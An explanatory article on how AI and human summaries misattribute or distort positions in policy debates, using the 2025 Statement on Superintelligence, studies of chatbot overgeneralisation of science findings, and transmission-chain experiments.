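# How AI summaries distort and misattribute positions in policy debates

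## What it takes to report someone's position faithfully

An AI summary of a policy debate is a language model's short account of what people or organisations have argued about a law, regulation or other public decision. Governments use these summaries when a consultation brings in thousands of replies, news services offer them to readers, and researchers use them to cover more speeches and submissions than they could read. Most people who see a summary never open the originals, so a mistake about who wants what can spread widely before anyone catches it.

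Misattribution means crediting a speaker with a position, a reason or a quotation that is not theirs. Reporters, clerks and press officers misattributed positions long before language models existed, which makes it hard to say whether AI has made the problem worse. Defining a mistake also takes some care, because a paraphrase can get most parts of a policy position right and still mislead. Those parts are the action favoured, its object, its conditions, its strength and the reasons given.

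### One sentence, taken apart

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a thirty-word demand. In the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on the campaign's site, the signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They want it to stay in force until there is "strong public buy-in" as well as "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The organiser's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), gives the same words.

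The statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, not on AI in general, and a prohibition is stronger than a warning or a request for study. It could be lifted only if two conditions were both met. The opening paragraph, above the statement, describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" and welcomes "innovative AI tools". It also gives the reasons for the prohibition, which range from economic obsolescence to possible human extinction.

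The number of people who signed the letter depends on the date. CyberScoop counted more than 700 when the letter came out, and a later Future of Life Institute page gives 134,015. Both numbers can be right, so a summary that uses one should also give its date.

### Four ways to get it wrong

The paraphrases in this table are invented. Each changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

| Paraphrase | What changed | Type |
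|---|---|---|
| The signatories want a prohibition on advanced AI until scientists agree it will be safe and the public backs it. | The object is wider | Strengthening |
| The signatories want a prohibition on the development of superintelligence. | Both conditions are gone | Omission |
| The signatories are worried about where superintelligence could lead. | The demand has become a worry | Softening |
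| Sam Altman wants a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it will be safe and the public backs it. | The speaker is wrong | Misattribution |

**Strengthening** makes a claim more certain, broader or more demanding than the source. Human journalists did all three to this statement or the remarks around it. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) described a ban on research that "could lead to" superintelligence, which would include much work that isn't an attempt to build it. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) changed the target to artificial general intelligence and explained it as AI that does "many tasks" better than humans, a far lower bar than essentially all tasks. FBC News' *Prince Harry joins call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) said the ban would last until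 the public "demands" the technology, though people can accept a technology without demanding it.

Leaving out one word can add certainty, the third kind of strengthening. The statement's site includes a remark that Altman, the head of OpenAI, made in 2015. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* quotes him as writing that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's continued existence. The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* starts the quotation after "probably".

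**Softening**, by contrast, makes a claim less certain, narrower or less demanding. The Daily Beast did this too, in the same article. In its headline the signatories warn, and in its second paragraph they call for "limits", although the first paragraph had correctly reported a ban. The article also misquotes the scientific condition as consensus that superintelligence "can be developed" safely, where the signatories wrote "will be done". Scientists might agree that a safe method exists but doubt that the companies would use it, which would satisfy the misquoted condition but not the real one. A later declaration, *Say No To Reckless AI*, has nearly the same clause with "can be done", so a summariser working from both documents could easily swap the wordings.

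**Omission** means leaving out a position, condition or speaker whose absence changes what a reader would conclude. Leaving out the public's consent is an omission, but leaving out Prince Harry's comment on the statement is not, because readers don't need it to understand the demand. The summary sentence in Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) describes a pause until the technology is "proven safe and controllable", and the opening of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also gives only the scientific condition. CyberScoop kept both conditions but merged them, so that scientists would have to agree on whether the public approves. If a summary drops both conditions, the prohibition looks permanent and the signatories seem to want more than they do. If it drops only public consent, the prohibition looks easier to lift and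 they seem to want less.

**Misattribution**, in its simplest form, credits a position to someone who didn't take it. Altman did not sign the 2025 statement. Gizmodo lists him, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, the White House adviser David Sacks and Elon Musk as people whose comments appear alongside it without their signatures. A hurried reader, or a model working from the page's text, could take the comments for endorsements. Either could also confuse the statement with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" but did not ask for a prohibition. The Center lists both Altman and Amodei as signatories of that one. SiliconANGLE noted that two employees of OpenAI and Anthropic did sign in 2025, but their signatures do not commit their employers. A primary source can also be temporarily wrong.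 Pirate Wires reported that an early version of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause in AI training, carried fake signatures from Altman and Bill Gates.

In a wider sense, misattribution also covers the other types, because a summariser who names a speaker but materially alters their position attributes to them a view they don't hold. For example, "Stuart Russell wants all advanced AI prohibited" is a misattribution even though it names a real signatory.

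Apart from the invented ones, all these examples are the work of human journalists. The incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a machine-written one. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, should that ever become necessary. The OECD's page on the statement, *AI Industry Employees Petition US Government to Slow AI Development* (2026), has two passages labelled "AI generated". The first describes the request fairly well, as one for mechanisms to control the pace of development. The second calls it a "petition to slow AI development", which turns a request for the ability to slow down into a request to slow down. The page doesn't show whether the model made that change itself or took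 it from a news headline.

### When the speakers disagree about their own words

Checking a paraphrase against its source is mostly mechanical for a number or a name, but it is harder when the people who signed a text read it differently. In the organiser's press release, Russell, a computer scientist and a signatory, says this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. In the same release, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says experts "want to ban it". The release also includes a looser paraphrase, in which the prohibition lasts until the technology "is reliably safe", with no mention of the scientists' agreement that the statement requires.

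In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, denies that it calls for pausing AI now. He reasons that its loudest opponents do not expect superintelligence within the next few years, and if they are right, a sensible prohibition would hardly affect current work in that time. He also reports the opposite reading. The policy writer Dean Ball could not see how existing research would proceed under an "until proven safe" rule, and Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

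A summariser cannot settle that argument, but does not need to settle it to report both positions faithfully. "The signatories call for a prohibition" and "Krishnan regards it as a call to stop AI" are both faithful summaries. "The signatories call for AI to stop" is unfaithful because it attributes Krishnan's interpretation to the signatories. A summary of Russell's view must likewise include his remark that he does not mean an ordinary ban, whether or not the summariser finds it convincing.

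### One speaker or many

Everything so far concerns **attributed summaries**, which report what one named person or group holds. A consultation usually ends in an **aggregate summary**, which describes the views of the respondents as a whole, mostly without names. An aggregate summary can go wrong in a way that checking each sentence will not catch.

Suppose a government proposes that companies should need a licence before they train the largest AI models, and six (invented) submissions arrive.

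| Respondent | Submission |
|---|---|
| Hospital group | Yes, require a licence. |
| Trade union | Yes, and give workers a seat on the licensing board. |
| Large AI developer | Yes, provided the licence replaces state rules. |
| Start-up association | No. A licence would shut out small firms. Make developers publish safety tests. |
| University laboratory | No. Pay independent auditors to inspect models. |
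| Civil liberties group | No. Officials would gain too much power. Enforce existing law more strictly. |

A summary can misrepresent respondents' positions even when each sentence has support. For example, a summary might read, "Respondents want stronger oversight of AI. They propose licensing, published safety tests and independent audits. Some stress the needs of small firms." All six do want more oversight of some sort, somebody proposed each measure, and the start-ups did mention small firms. But the government asked about a licence, and the summary omits that respondents split three against three on it. It also lists the tests and audits as though they belonged to the same programme as licensing, although the people who proposed them wanted them *instead of* a licence.

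**Flattening** means presenting divided views as agreement, or as a balance that no speaker proposed. A summary saying that respondents favour "a balanced approach combining licences with published tests" would be an example of the second, because none of the six asked for that combination. Saving space is a poor reason to flatten these views, since an accurate summary is only six words longer: "Three of six respondents support a licence, one of them only if it replaces state rules. Three oppose it and want published tests, audits or stricter enforcement instead."

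The example also separates faithfulness from coverage, which are easy to confuse. Faithfulness means that the source supports every statement in the summary, and formal standards exist for testing it. Coverage is the extent to which the source's views appear in the summary. The flattened version does well on faithfulness but badly on coverage, because it omits the "no licence" view.

People oversimplify opinion too. In a US poll that the Future of Life Institute published with its statement, 5% of respondents supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark said in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5% as an opponent of the race, including anyone who had no view.

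### How a language model writes a summary

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and other words less. The program draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

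A language model needs no separate component to summarise. The textbook chapter *Transformers and Large Language Models* describes putting "tl;dr" (short for "too long; didn't read") after an article and letting the model continue, which works because a summary tends to follow "tl;dr" in the model's training text. Current assistants respond to a plain request instead, because their developers have trained them further on instructions paired with suitable answers (instruction tuning), but they still write the summary one word at a time.

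The model can draw on the whole source as it writes, so it can copy a speaker's conditions exactly, and often does. But this basic procedure doesn't include checking each finished sentence against the source to see whether the speaker would accept it. Someone has to add that check, either in the request or in the product's design.

Shortening a position can also remove its conditions and hedges. The first ten words of the Statement on Superintelligence, ending at "superintelligence", form a complete sentence, and both conditions are in the other twenty. Anyone who has to report the statement in a dozen words will keep the first part, because a sentence needs a verb but can do without a condition. Hedges are as easy to lose, since Altman's remark is still grammatical without "probably". Human editors are under the same pressure. A model may be even more likely to drop conditions, because it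 was trained on many headlines that had already lost them, and the version without conditions may be the more probable one. This explanation is a plausible guess, though experimenters have found models turning cautious research findings into bolder ones.

### Comparing texts by number

Nobody can check thousands of submissions against a summary by eye, so researchers often have a computer estimate how close two texts are in meaning. They do this with **embeddings**, which are lists of numbers, often hundreds long, that a model computes for words, sentences or documents. You can think of each list as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Training arranges the arrows so that those for texts that use words in similar contexts point in similar directions.

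**Cosine similarity** measures how nearly two arrows, *a* and *b*, point the same way:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the arrows, so that only direction counts. The course notes *Gen AI for Sociology* give the range of the result as −1 to 1: it is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows in opposite directions. For two texts represented by (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), the top is −12 + 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0.

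A researcher can use the cosine similarity of embeddings to compare every submission with the summary. Those with low scores may be the ones the summary left out. A high score is better evidence that the summary covers a respondent's topic than that it gets the respondent's side right. "We support a licence for large models" and "We oppose a licence for large models" share their subject and nearly all their words, so an embedding may well place them close together.

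### What would count as making it worse

**Amplification** means misattribution that is more frequent, more one-sided or more widely spread than human summaries of the same material would produce. A language model can therefore misreport people without making misattribution worse. Each of these comparisons needs a human baseline, meaning the error rate of people who summarise the same material under comparable conditions, with the same length limit and purpose.

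We can tell whether a model makes misstatements more frequent only by comparing its error rate with that of human summarisers. A model that misstates a position in 12 summaries out of 100 is an improvement if human summarisers do so in 20, but it makes the problem three times as frequent if they do so in 4.

Errors are one-sided when most of them go in the same direction. Suppose humans make 20 errors, ten that strengthen the speaker's claim and ten that soften it, while a model makes 12, of which 11 strengthen it. The model is more accurate, but someone who reads a hundred of its summaries gets a more lopsided picture of the debate because its errors don't offset one another. The human figure is needed for comparison here too, since people's errors can also be one-sided. Headline writers, for example, have an incentive to prefer the bolder version of a claim.

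Spread is the number of readers who meet the same error. The journalists who covered the Statement on Superintelligence made different mistakes (one on the object, another on the public's role, another on a verb), so a reader of two or three reports could have noticed that they did not match. If most people instead ask the same few models, one wrong reading could reach nearly all of them, with no conflicting report to make them doubt it. But newspapers that reprint the same agency story also repeat its mistakes, so the fair comparison is between the reach of a model's error and the reach of the most common human error.

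The press reports above were selected because they contain errors, so they cannot provide a baseline error rate. Measuring one would require people and models to summarise the same texts, and someone to count the faithful summaries as well as the unfaithful ones.

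## How research claims grow stronger in press releases and chatbot summaries

Science is a good place to measure how claims grow stronger, because every later version can be checked against the published paper. People were strengthening research claims well before chatbots arrived. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared each release with the journal article behind it and with the news that followed, 668 stories in all.

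The researchers looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice more direct than the article's, causal claims that went beyond a correlation, and conclusions about humans that went beyond a study of animals or cells. They rated causal claims on a seven-step scale. A statement that drinking wine "is associated with" cancer ranked low, followed by statements that it "might increase" the risk and "can increase" it, with "increases" at the top. They counted a press release as exaggerated if its main claim ranked higher than the article's.

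| Kind of claim | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated after such a release | News that exaggerated after a sober release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Humans from animals or cells | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration in the news was already in the universities' press releases. The comparison doesn't prove that journalists copied it, since press officers and reporters may be tempted to exaggerate the same findings, but a gap between 81% and 18% is hard to explain by that alone. Releases with exaggerated advice were also only slightly more likely to make the news. Of these, 59% led to at least one story, compared with 52% of the others, and a difference that small could be chance.

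Press officers may have become more careful after an academic study of health news received wide publicity. According to *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, 28% of releases on correlational research overstated causation in 2014 and 13% did in 2015, after the publicity. Both figures are uncertain, and the drop may have had other causes.

Sumner and colleagues used the journal article as their baseline but did not assume that it was free of exaggeration. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly about 14,000 articles from eight journals stated their main result in different sections. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion section and stronger in the abstract. The ratings come from a single model, but if they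 are right, anyone who summarises only the abstract starts from a text that is already less cautious than the discussion.

### Ten chatbots and 4,900 summaries

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) asked whether chatbots also broaden findings. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from four leading medical journals and half from *Nature*, *Science* and two other multidisciplinary journals. All 100 full articles reported clinical studies.

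Two coders marked each conclusion as "restricted" or "generalised". A conclusion counted as generalised if it had at least one of three markers. A third coder, who did not know which texts were summaries, checked 100 of the conclusions, with good agreement.

The first marker is a generic statement, which describes a whole category without a quantifier such as "many" or "75%". One trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's model LLaMA 3.3 left out the dose, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

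Summaries can also strengthen a claim by changing the past tense to the present. According to one abstract, drinking coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats. In ChatGPT's summary, coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which makes a result about the people in one trial read like a general fact about coffee.

The third marker is a recommendation for action. In one abstract, researchers wrote that their findings had "immediate implications for government communicators". Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, added the advice that communicators "should consider using more formal communication designs".

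Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 drew a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries did so after a plain request and after one with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
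| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 | 51 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89 | 93 |

The study's best-known result, that the worst models overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases, comes from these counts. The low end is DeepSeek's 46 summaries minus the 20 abstracts, and the high end is LLaMA 3.3's 93 minus the same 20. The range covers those two models and ChatGPT-4o, across several ways of asking. It is also a net figure, since DeepSeek broadened 29 conclusions and narrowed three after a plain request, a net of 26.

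The worst models broadened conclusions far more often than they narrowed them. LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 conclusions and narrowed two after a plain request, but Claude 2 broadened ten and narrowed 13 when it summarised all 200 abstracts. Summaries from the three Claude models and GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the abstracts in how broadly they stated conclusions. Several newer models did worse than older ones, though ChatGPT-4.5 did better than its predecessor.

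Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more common in every model that Peters and Chin-Yee tested that way except Claude 3.5, and nearly doubled the odds of one across the models. The result only just passed their threshold for significance, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but DeepSeek's jump from 46 to 87 is hard to dismiss. Peters and Chin-Yee guess that the request works like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. A third request, to take a deep breath and work step by step, made no significant difference overall.

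### How much the 2025 study can bear

*NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors, had published human-written summaries of the same 100 full articles, and these were not significantly more general than the articles themselves. The chatbots' summaries were significantly more general than the articles, with an odds ratio of 6.72. Comparing the chatbots' summaries with those in Journal Watch gave an odds ratio of 4.85, which Peters and Chin-Yee describe as "nearly five times more likely".

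The odds of a feature are the number of cases with it divided by the number without it. Between the medical abstracts and LLaMA 3.3's summaries, the share of generalised conclusions rose from 20% to 89%, about 4.5-fold, while the odds rose from 20/80 to 89/11, about 32-fold. When generalised summaries are common, an odds ratio of 4.85 therefore means there are rather less than five times as many of them.

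The odds ratio of 4.85 also combines models with very different results. Compared with Journal Watch, the odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo and about 29 for DeepSeek. This comparison did not include Claude, which stayed closest to the abstracts.

The choice of human summarisers matters as much. Journal Watch's authors are specialists who write for other specialists and have little reason to excite anyone. The chatbots would probably have compared better with university press officers, given what Sumner and colleagues found, although the two studies define exaggeration too differently for a direct comparison. The chatbots overgeneralised more than careful experts did, but the study leaves open whether they also overgeneralised more than the press releases or news stories that most people would otherwise have read.

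People also misreported the study. *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, a press release from Peters's own university, Utrecht, said the models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. Peters and Chin-Yee had counted conclusions broader than the source, and had explicitly not judged whether the evidence supported them. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* then applied the fivefold figure to "ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek" and to all 4,900 summaries, although it came from 600 summaries, none of them by a Llama model.

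The effect also depends on the kind of text. Only 20 of the medical abstracts drew generalised conclusions, compared with 88 of the 100 other abstracts, so few of the others were left to broaden. Given a plain request for summaries, GPT-4 Turbo raised the count from 20 to 50 in medicine and from 88 to 91 in the rest. GPT-3.5 raised it by 14 in medicine and not at all elsewhere. The study is therefore mostly evidence about medical writing, where authors tend to report results cautiously and in the past tense.

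Changes in tense may account for many of the broadened conclusions the coders counted. Generic statements are in the present tense by definition, and recommendations nearly always are. In the detailed results for the four older models, the number of summaries that broadened a conclusion equals the number that changed from past to present tense in every condition. Some of those summaries also left out a dose or a patient group, as with dulaglutide, but others may have changed little except the tense of the verb.

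Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake depends on what one thinks summaries are for. A doctor who asks for the gist of a trial may want to know what the drug does in general, rather than what it did in that trial. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements can be warranted and useful, but reply that someone who asks only for a summary has not asked for a broader conclusion. That reply seems right for summaries that attribute claims to a paper, since the researchers may have chosen the narrower claim on purpose.

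### How people and chatbots read a generic statement

Not all readers interpret a change of tense the same way. In *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (2025), participants rated generic health headlines as slightly more generalisable than headlines with "some", but no more generalisable than headlines in the past tense. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) did find a difference in a larger comparison, *Generics in science communication*. They showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople (people with at most an undergraduate degree) and 240 people with higher degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Each conclusion appeared in generic form ("statins reduce" the risk of heart trouble), in the past tense, or hedged with "might" or "the study suggests".

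Participants rated the past-tense version about a third of a point lower than the generic one on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". The difference was much larger among psychologists than among laypeople. Psychologists also rated the generic version itself 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated it 0.48 points lower. A scientist who writes "statins reduce" may therefore mean something narrower than the public understands.

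ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions 50 times each, and their ratings were even higher than the laypeople's, by 0.25 and 0.53 points. Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a typical finding. Of the people who chose one, 64% preferred "this study suggests" and 6% preferred the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 picked the bare generic in 26 of its 50 answers, often explaining that it was direct and easy to understand, but DeepSeek picked it only twice. The models were answering a questionnaire rather than writing summaries. Their answers fit the idea that chatbots write generics because their training has tied such wording to good reporting. DeepSeek's choice of wording fits that idea badly, though, since an earlier DeepSeek model had been among the worst at summarising.

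### Retests on newer models

Peters and Chin-Yee collected their last summaries in March 2025, and every model in their study is now old. The closest thing to a retest on 2026 models is *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which measures certainty instead of scope. Models paraphrased 397 single-sentence scientific findings or rewrote them as if for the *New York Times*. Another model, which wasn't told which text was the original, then judged whether one version sounded more certain. Its judgments matched the average human judgment better than a typical person's did, although people agreed only weakly with one another.

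Five models, most of them small, changed the certainty of 38 to 64% of the findings when they paraphrased, and of 44 to 75% when they wrote news. Larger versions had similar rates in the news task, with GPT-5.4 changing 46%, Claude Opus 4.7 changing 56% and Gemini 3.5 Flash changing 70%. Gemini made half of all the findings more certain, while GPT-5.4 did so for only 15%, and most of its changes made findings less certain.

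When the five models worked on 500 whole academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of fewer claims, between 15 and 25%, but the changes were more lopsided. The models raised certainty three to eleven times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues call this initial evidence because they had not checked the judge against people on long texts.

They also ran the same judge over sentences that human journalists wrote about the same findings, and it detected a change in 24% of them, well below any model's rate in the news task. But the journalists had different instructions and more context, and the researchers kept only pairs of sentences that matched closely in content, which probably excluded some of the worst human distortions. The comparison is therefore only suggestive evidence of amplification.

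Two recommendations that Peters and Chin-Yee made in 2025 now look doubtful. They recommended Claude, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the worst models in Belem and colleagues' newer study, on its news task. They also recommended a temperature of zero, which makes a model always pick the most probable next word. In their study, this setting cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%, but in the newer study it made every model change the certainty of claims more often. Both results could be right, because a claim's scope and its certainty are different properties.

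Asking for accuracy worked better in this study. Belem and colleagues added three instructions: keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and keep the degree of certainty. Together, they cut the share of altered findings from 64% to 42% in the news task and from 51% to 40% in paraphrasing. The first two instructions reduced both strengthening and softening but left them uneven. Only the instruction about certainty brought the two close to balance.

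Researchers have also begun to test longer AI-written text. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) examines reports that AI agents compile from many documents. Most existing checks of such reports test whether at least one retrieved source supports a claim, so a claim can pass even if other retrieved documents contradict it.

### From findings to policy positions

None of these experiments used policy statements, but some of their findings might still apply. In a hypothetical submission, a trade association writes, "Most of our members think the government should consider requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety tests, which could prevent accidents."

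| In the submission | In a strengthened summary | What a reader would wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| most of our members | members | The association is unanimous. |
| the largest AI developers | AI developers | Small firms would have to publish tests too. |
| should consider requiring | should require | The members have settled on a legal duty. |
| could prevent accidents | will prevent accidents | The members are sure that it would work. |

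Of these changes to research claims, the loss of quantifiers applies most directly to summaries of policy debates. "Members think" is a generic, like "statins reduce", and both hide a minority. A missing quantifier misstates how far a research result reaches, and in a policy summary it also misstates who holds the view, which makes it a small case of flattening.

Modal verbs are harder because some express likelihood and others express what somebody ought to do. "Could" in the submission expresses likelihood, like "might" in a research paper, and Belem and colleagues' method would apply to it with little change. Replacing "should" with "must", however, strengthens a demand without making any factual claim more certain. Sumner and colleagues' scale for advice, which runs from none through hints to explicit instructions, is closer to what a test would need. A policy version might run from "is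 worth considering" through "should consider" and "should" to "must". The lower steps matter because "consider" may be the only word that a divided membership could agree on.

The marker for recommendations, however, would not work for most policy submissions. A new recommendation is a warning sign in a summary of a clinical trial, but a policy submission usually contains one already, so the original and the summary would both count as generalised and comparing them would show no difference. The marker would still work for witnesses who only give evidence. If a university tells a parliamentary committee that audits miss some failures, and the summary says the university called for stricter audits, the summary attributes to it a position it did not take.

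The present tense would also fail as a marker, because people normally state their positions in it. But the tense does matter when a position is old. Sam Altman warned about superhuman machine intelligence in 2015, and "Altman warns" would present that as his current view.

These error rates should not be applied to policy submissions, because the kind of text makes a large difference. The same five models that altered 38 to 64% of scientific findings in paraphrase altered only 24 to 38% of sentences from X-ray reports, and the rate for policy submissions could be higher or lower than either. The closest published case is encouraging. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* compared model and expert summaries of a medical consensus on rehabilitation after knee injuries, which, like a policy paper, records what a group agreed to recommend.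 The models' summaries did not score significantly differently from the experts', whatever the prompt. But the study covered only one document, and a summary can score well overall even if it drops a word like "consider" that makes a recommendation tentative.

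## What repeated retelling does to a message

Most of the experiments on research claims tested a single rewriting, but a policy statement often goes through several. A reporter writes about the statement, a chatbot summarises the article, an official pastes the summary into a briefing, and the minister may read only the briefing.

A message can lose a lot even when each retelling is fairly careful. If each retelling keeps a condition with probability 0.9, the chance that the condition survives five retellings is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The Statement on Superintelligence has two conditions. If each has that chance independently, both survive five retellings only about 35% of the time.

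The calculation assumes independence, meaning that each retelling has a 90% chance of keeping any remaining condition, regardless of what happened to it earlier. Real chains may break this assumption in either direction. If half of all conditions always survive and the other half survive each retelling with probability 0.8, the first retelling still keeps 90% on average, but five retellings keep 66% rather than 59%. This is because the conditions left after a few retellings are mostly the ones that always survive. A condition can also become easier to lose, for example if one writer moves it to the last sentence and the next writer cuts that sentence. Anyone who goes back to the original document can also restore conditions that later versions dropped.

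### Chains of people

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett described the standard experiment in his book *Remembering* (1932). One participant reads a story and retells it, a second retells the first participant's version, and so on. The best-known story he used, a Native American tale called "The War of the Ghosts", grew shorter and more conventional as people passed it on. Psychologists call this design a **transmission chain**. They keep every version, so they can see at which step a detail disappeared.

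Newer experiments often change a single detail to see what helps a story survive. In *From Storytelling to Facebook*, 1,080 people formed 360 chains of three. One story described a disease outbreak at an invented hospital. Half of its chains received a version that blamed contaminated faeces, and the other half received the same story with a neutral detail instead, so any difference in how well the two details survived would come from the disgust.

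Decades of research on retelling, summarized in *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026), found that as people retell a message, it becomes simpler and more like other messages, it expresses less uncertainty, and its claims become detached from whoever made them. According to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, people also retain negative events better than positive ones, social information better than non-social, and details that fit a stereotype better than details that contradict it.

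*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) outlines one theory of why this happens, in which people who see only the previous version of a message fill its gaps with what they expect, so the message drifts toward their expectations and away from the evidence. If that is right, speakers with surprising positions are most at risk in a policy debate. A trade union that opposes a worker-protection rule could easily be reported as supporting it after a few retellings.

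### ChatGPT with the same stories

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT the stories from five human studies. They asked it to shorten each story, allowing it to omit information, and then to shorten its own summary twice more. They ran five such chains per study.

| Material | Kind of content that survived better | Kind that survived worse |
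|---|---|---|
| A couple's dinner party | Fits gender stereotypes (the wife cooks) | Contradicts them (she goes out for drinks) |
| A flight to Australia | Negative (a neighbour with a nasty cold) | Positive (a move to business class) |
| A student's life | Social (an affair with a professor) | Non-social (waking up late) |
| A report on running shoes | Threats (sprained ankles) | Neutral or merely unpleasant facts |
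| Two creation myths | Negative, social or biologically strange | Everything else |

In all five cases, ChatGPT favoured the same kind of content as people had. It also resolved ambiguities the way people do. In the flight story, a man takes an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft, and the summaries mostly chose the negative reading. A summariser with that bias could turn a neutral remark about a regulation into a complaint.

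ChatGPT also differed from people in two smaller ways. It kept gossip better than other social information, which people had not done. The human chains at first kept details that broke a stereotype better than details that fit it, and only later did this reverse, while ChatGPT kept the details that fit better from its first summary.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield compared the direction of ChatGPT's and people's preferences, so their results do not show whether ChatGPT's were stronger. They also counted only what survived from the original. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* also counted what the retellers made up, and people made up more than ChatGPT. In that study, 1,068 raters found that the stories' emotions stayed stable overall, which suggests that new material can offset a bias in what is kept. Inventions can be worse than losses for attribution, because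 an invented reason attributes to the speaker a view that nobody expressed.

### Longer chains of models

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran much longer chains, of 50 steps. They gave six models 20 human-written texts and one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They ran each combination of model, text and instruction five times, for a total of 1,800 chains. At every step they measured the text's toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

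They wanted to know whether different texts end up in the same place, which they call an **attractor**. To find out, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial score:

final = *I* + *s* × initial

If *s* is 0, every chain ends at the same score, wherever it began. If *s* is between 0 and 1, each repetition moves a text toward *I*/(1 − *s*) and closes a fraction 1 − *s* of the remaining gap. For instance, with *I* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.5, every text moves toward 0.6, and one that starts at 0 goes to 0.3, then 0.45, then 0.525.

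Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor, a value that texts moved toward as they were retold. The pull was weakest for rephrasing and strongest for continuing, so a narrower instruction reduced the drift. Toxicity had the strongest attractor, close to zero. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, and GPT-4o mini lengthened them. But none of the four measures would detect a summary that kept the tone of a submission and reversed its position.

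*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether facts stay accurate through repeated translation. Two small models translated texts of 100 to 200 words from English into another language and back, 100 times. Another model then split each result into single facts and checked them against the original. In news articles, facts disappeared about five times as fast through Thai as through French. When the translation chains combined four languages and two models, only about 5% of the facts in the tenth version matched the original.

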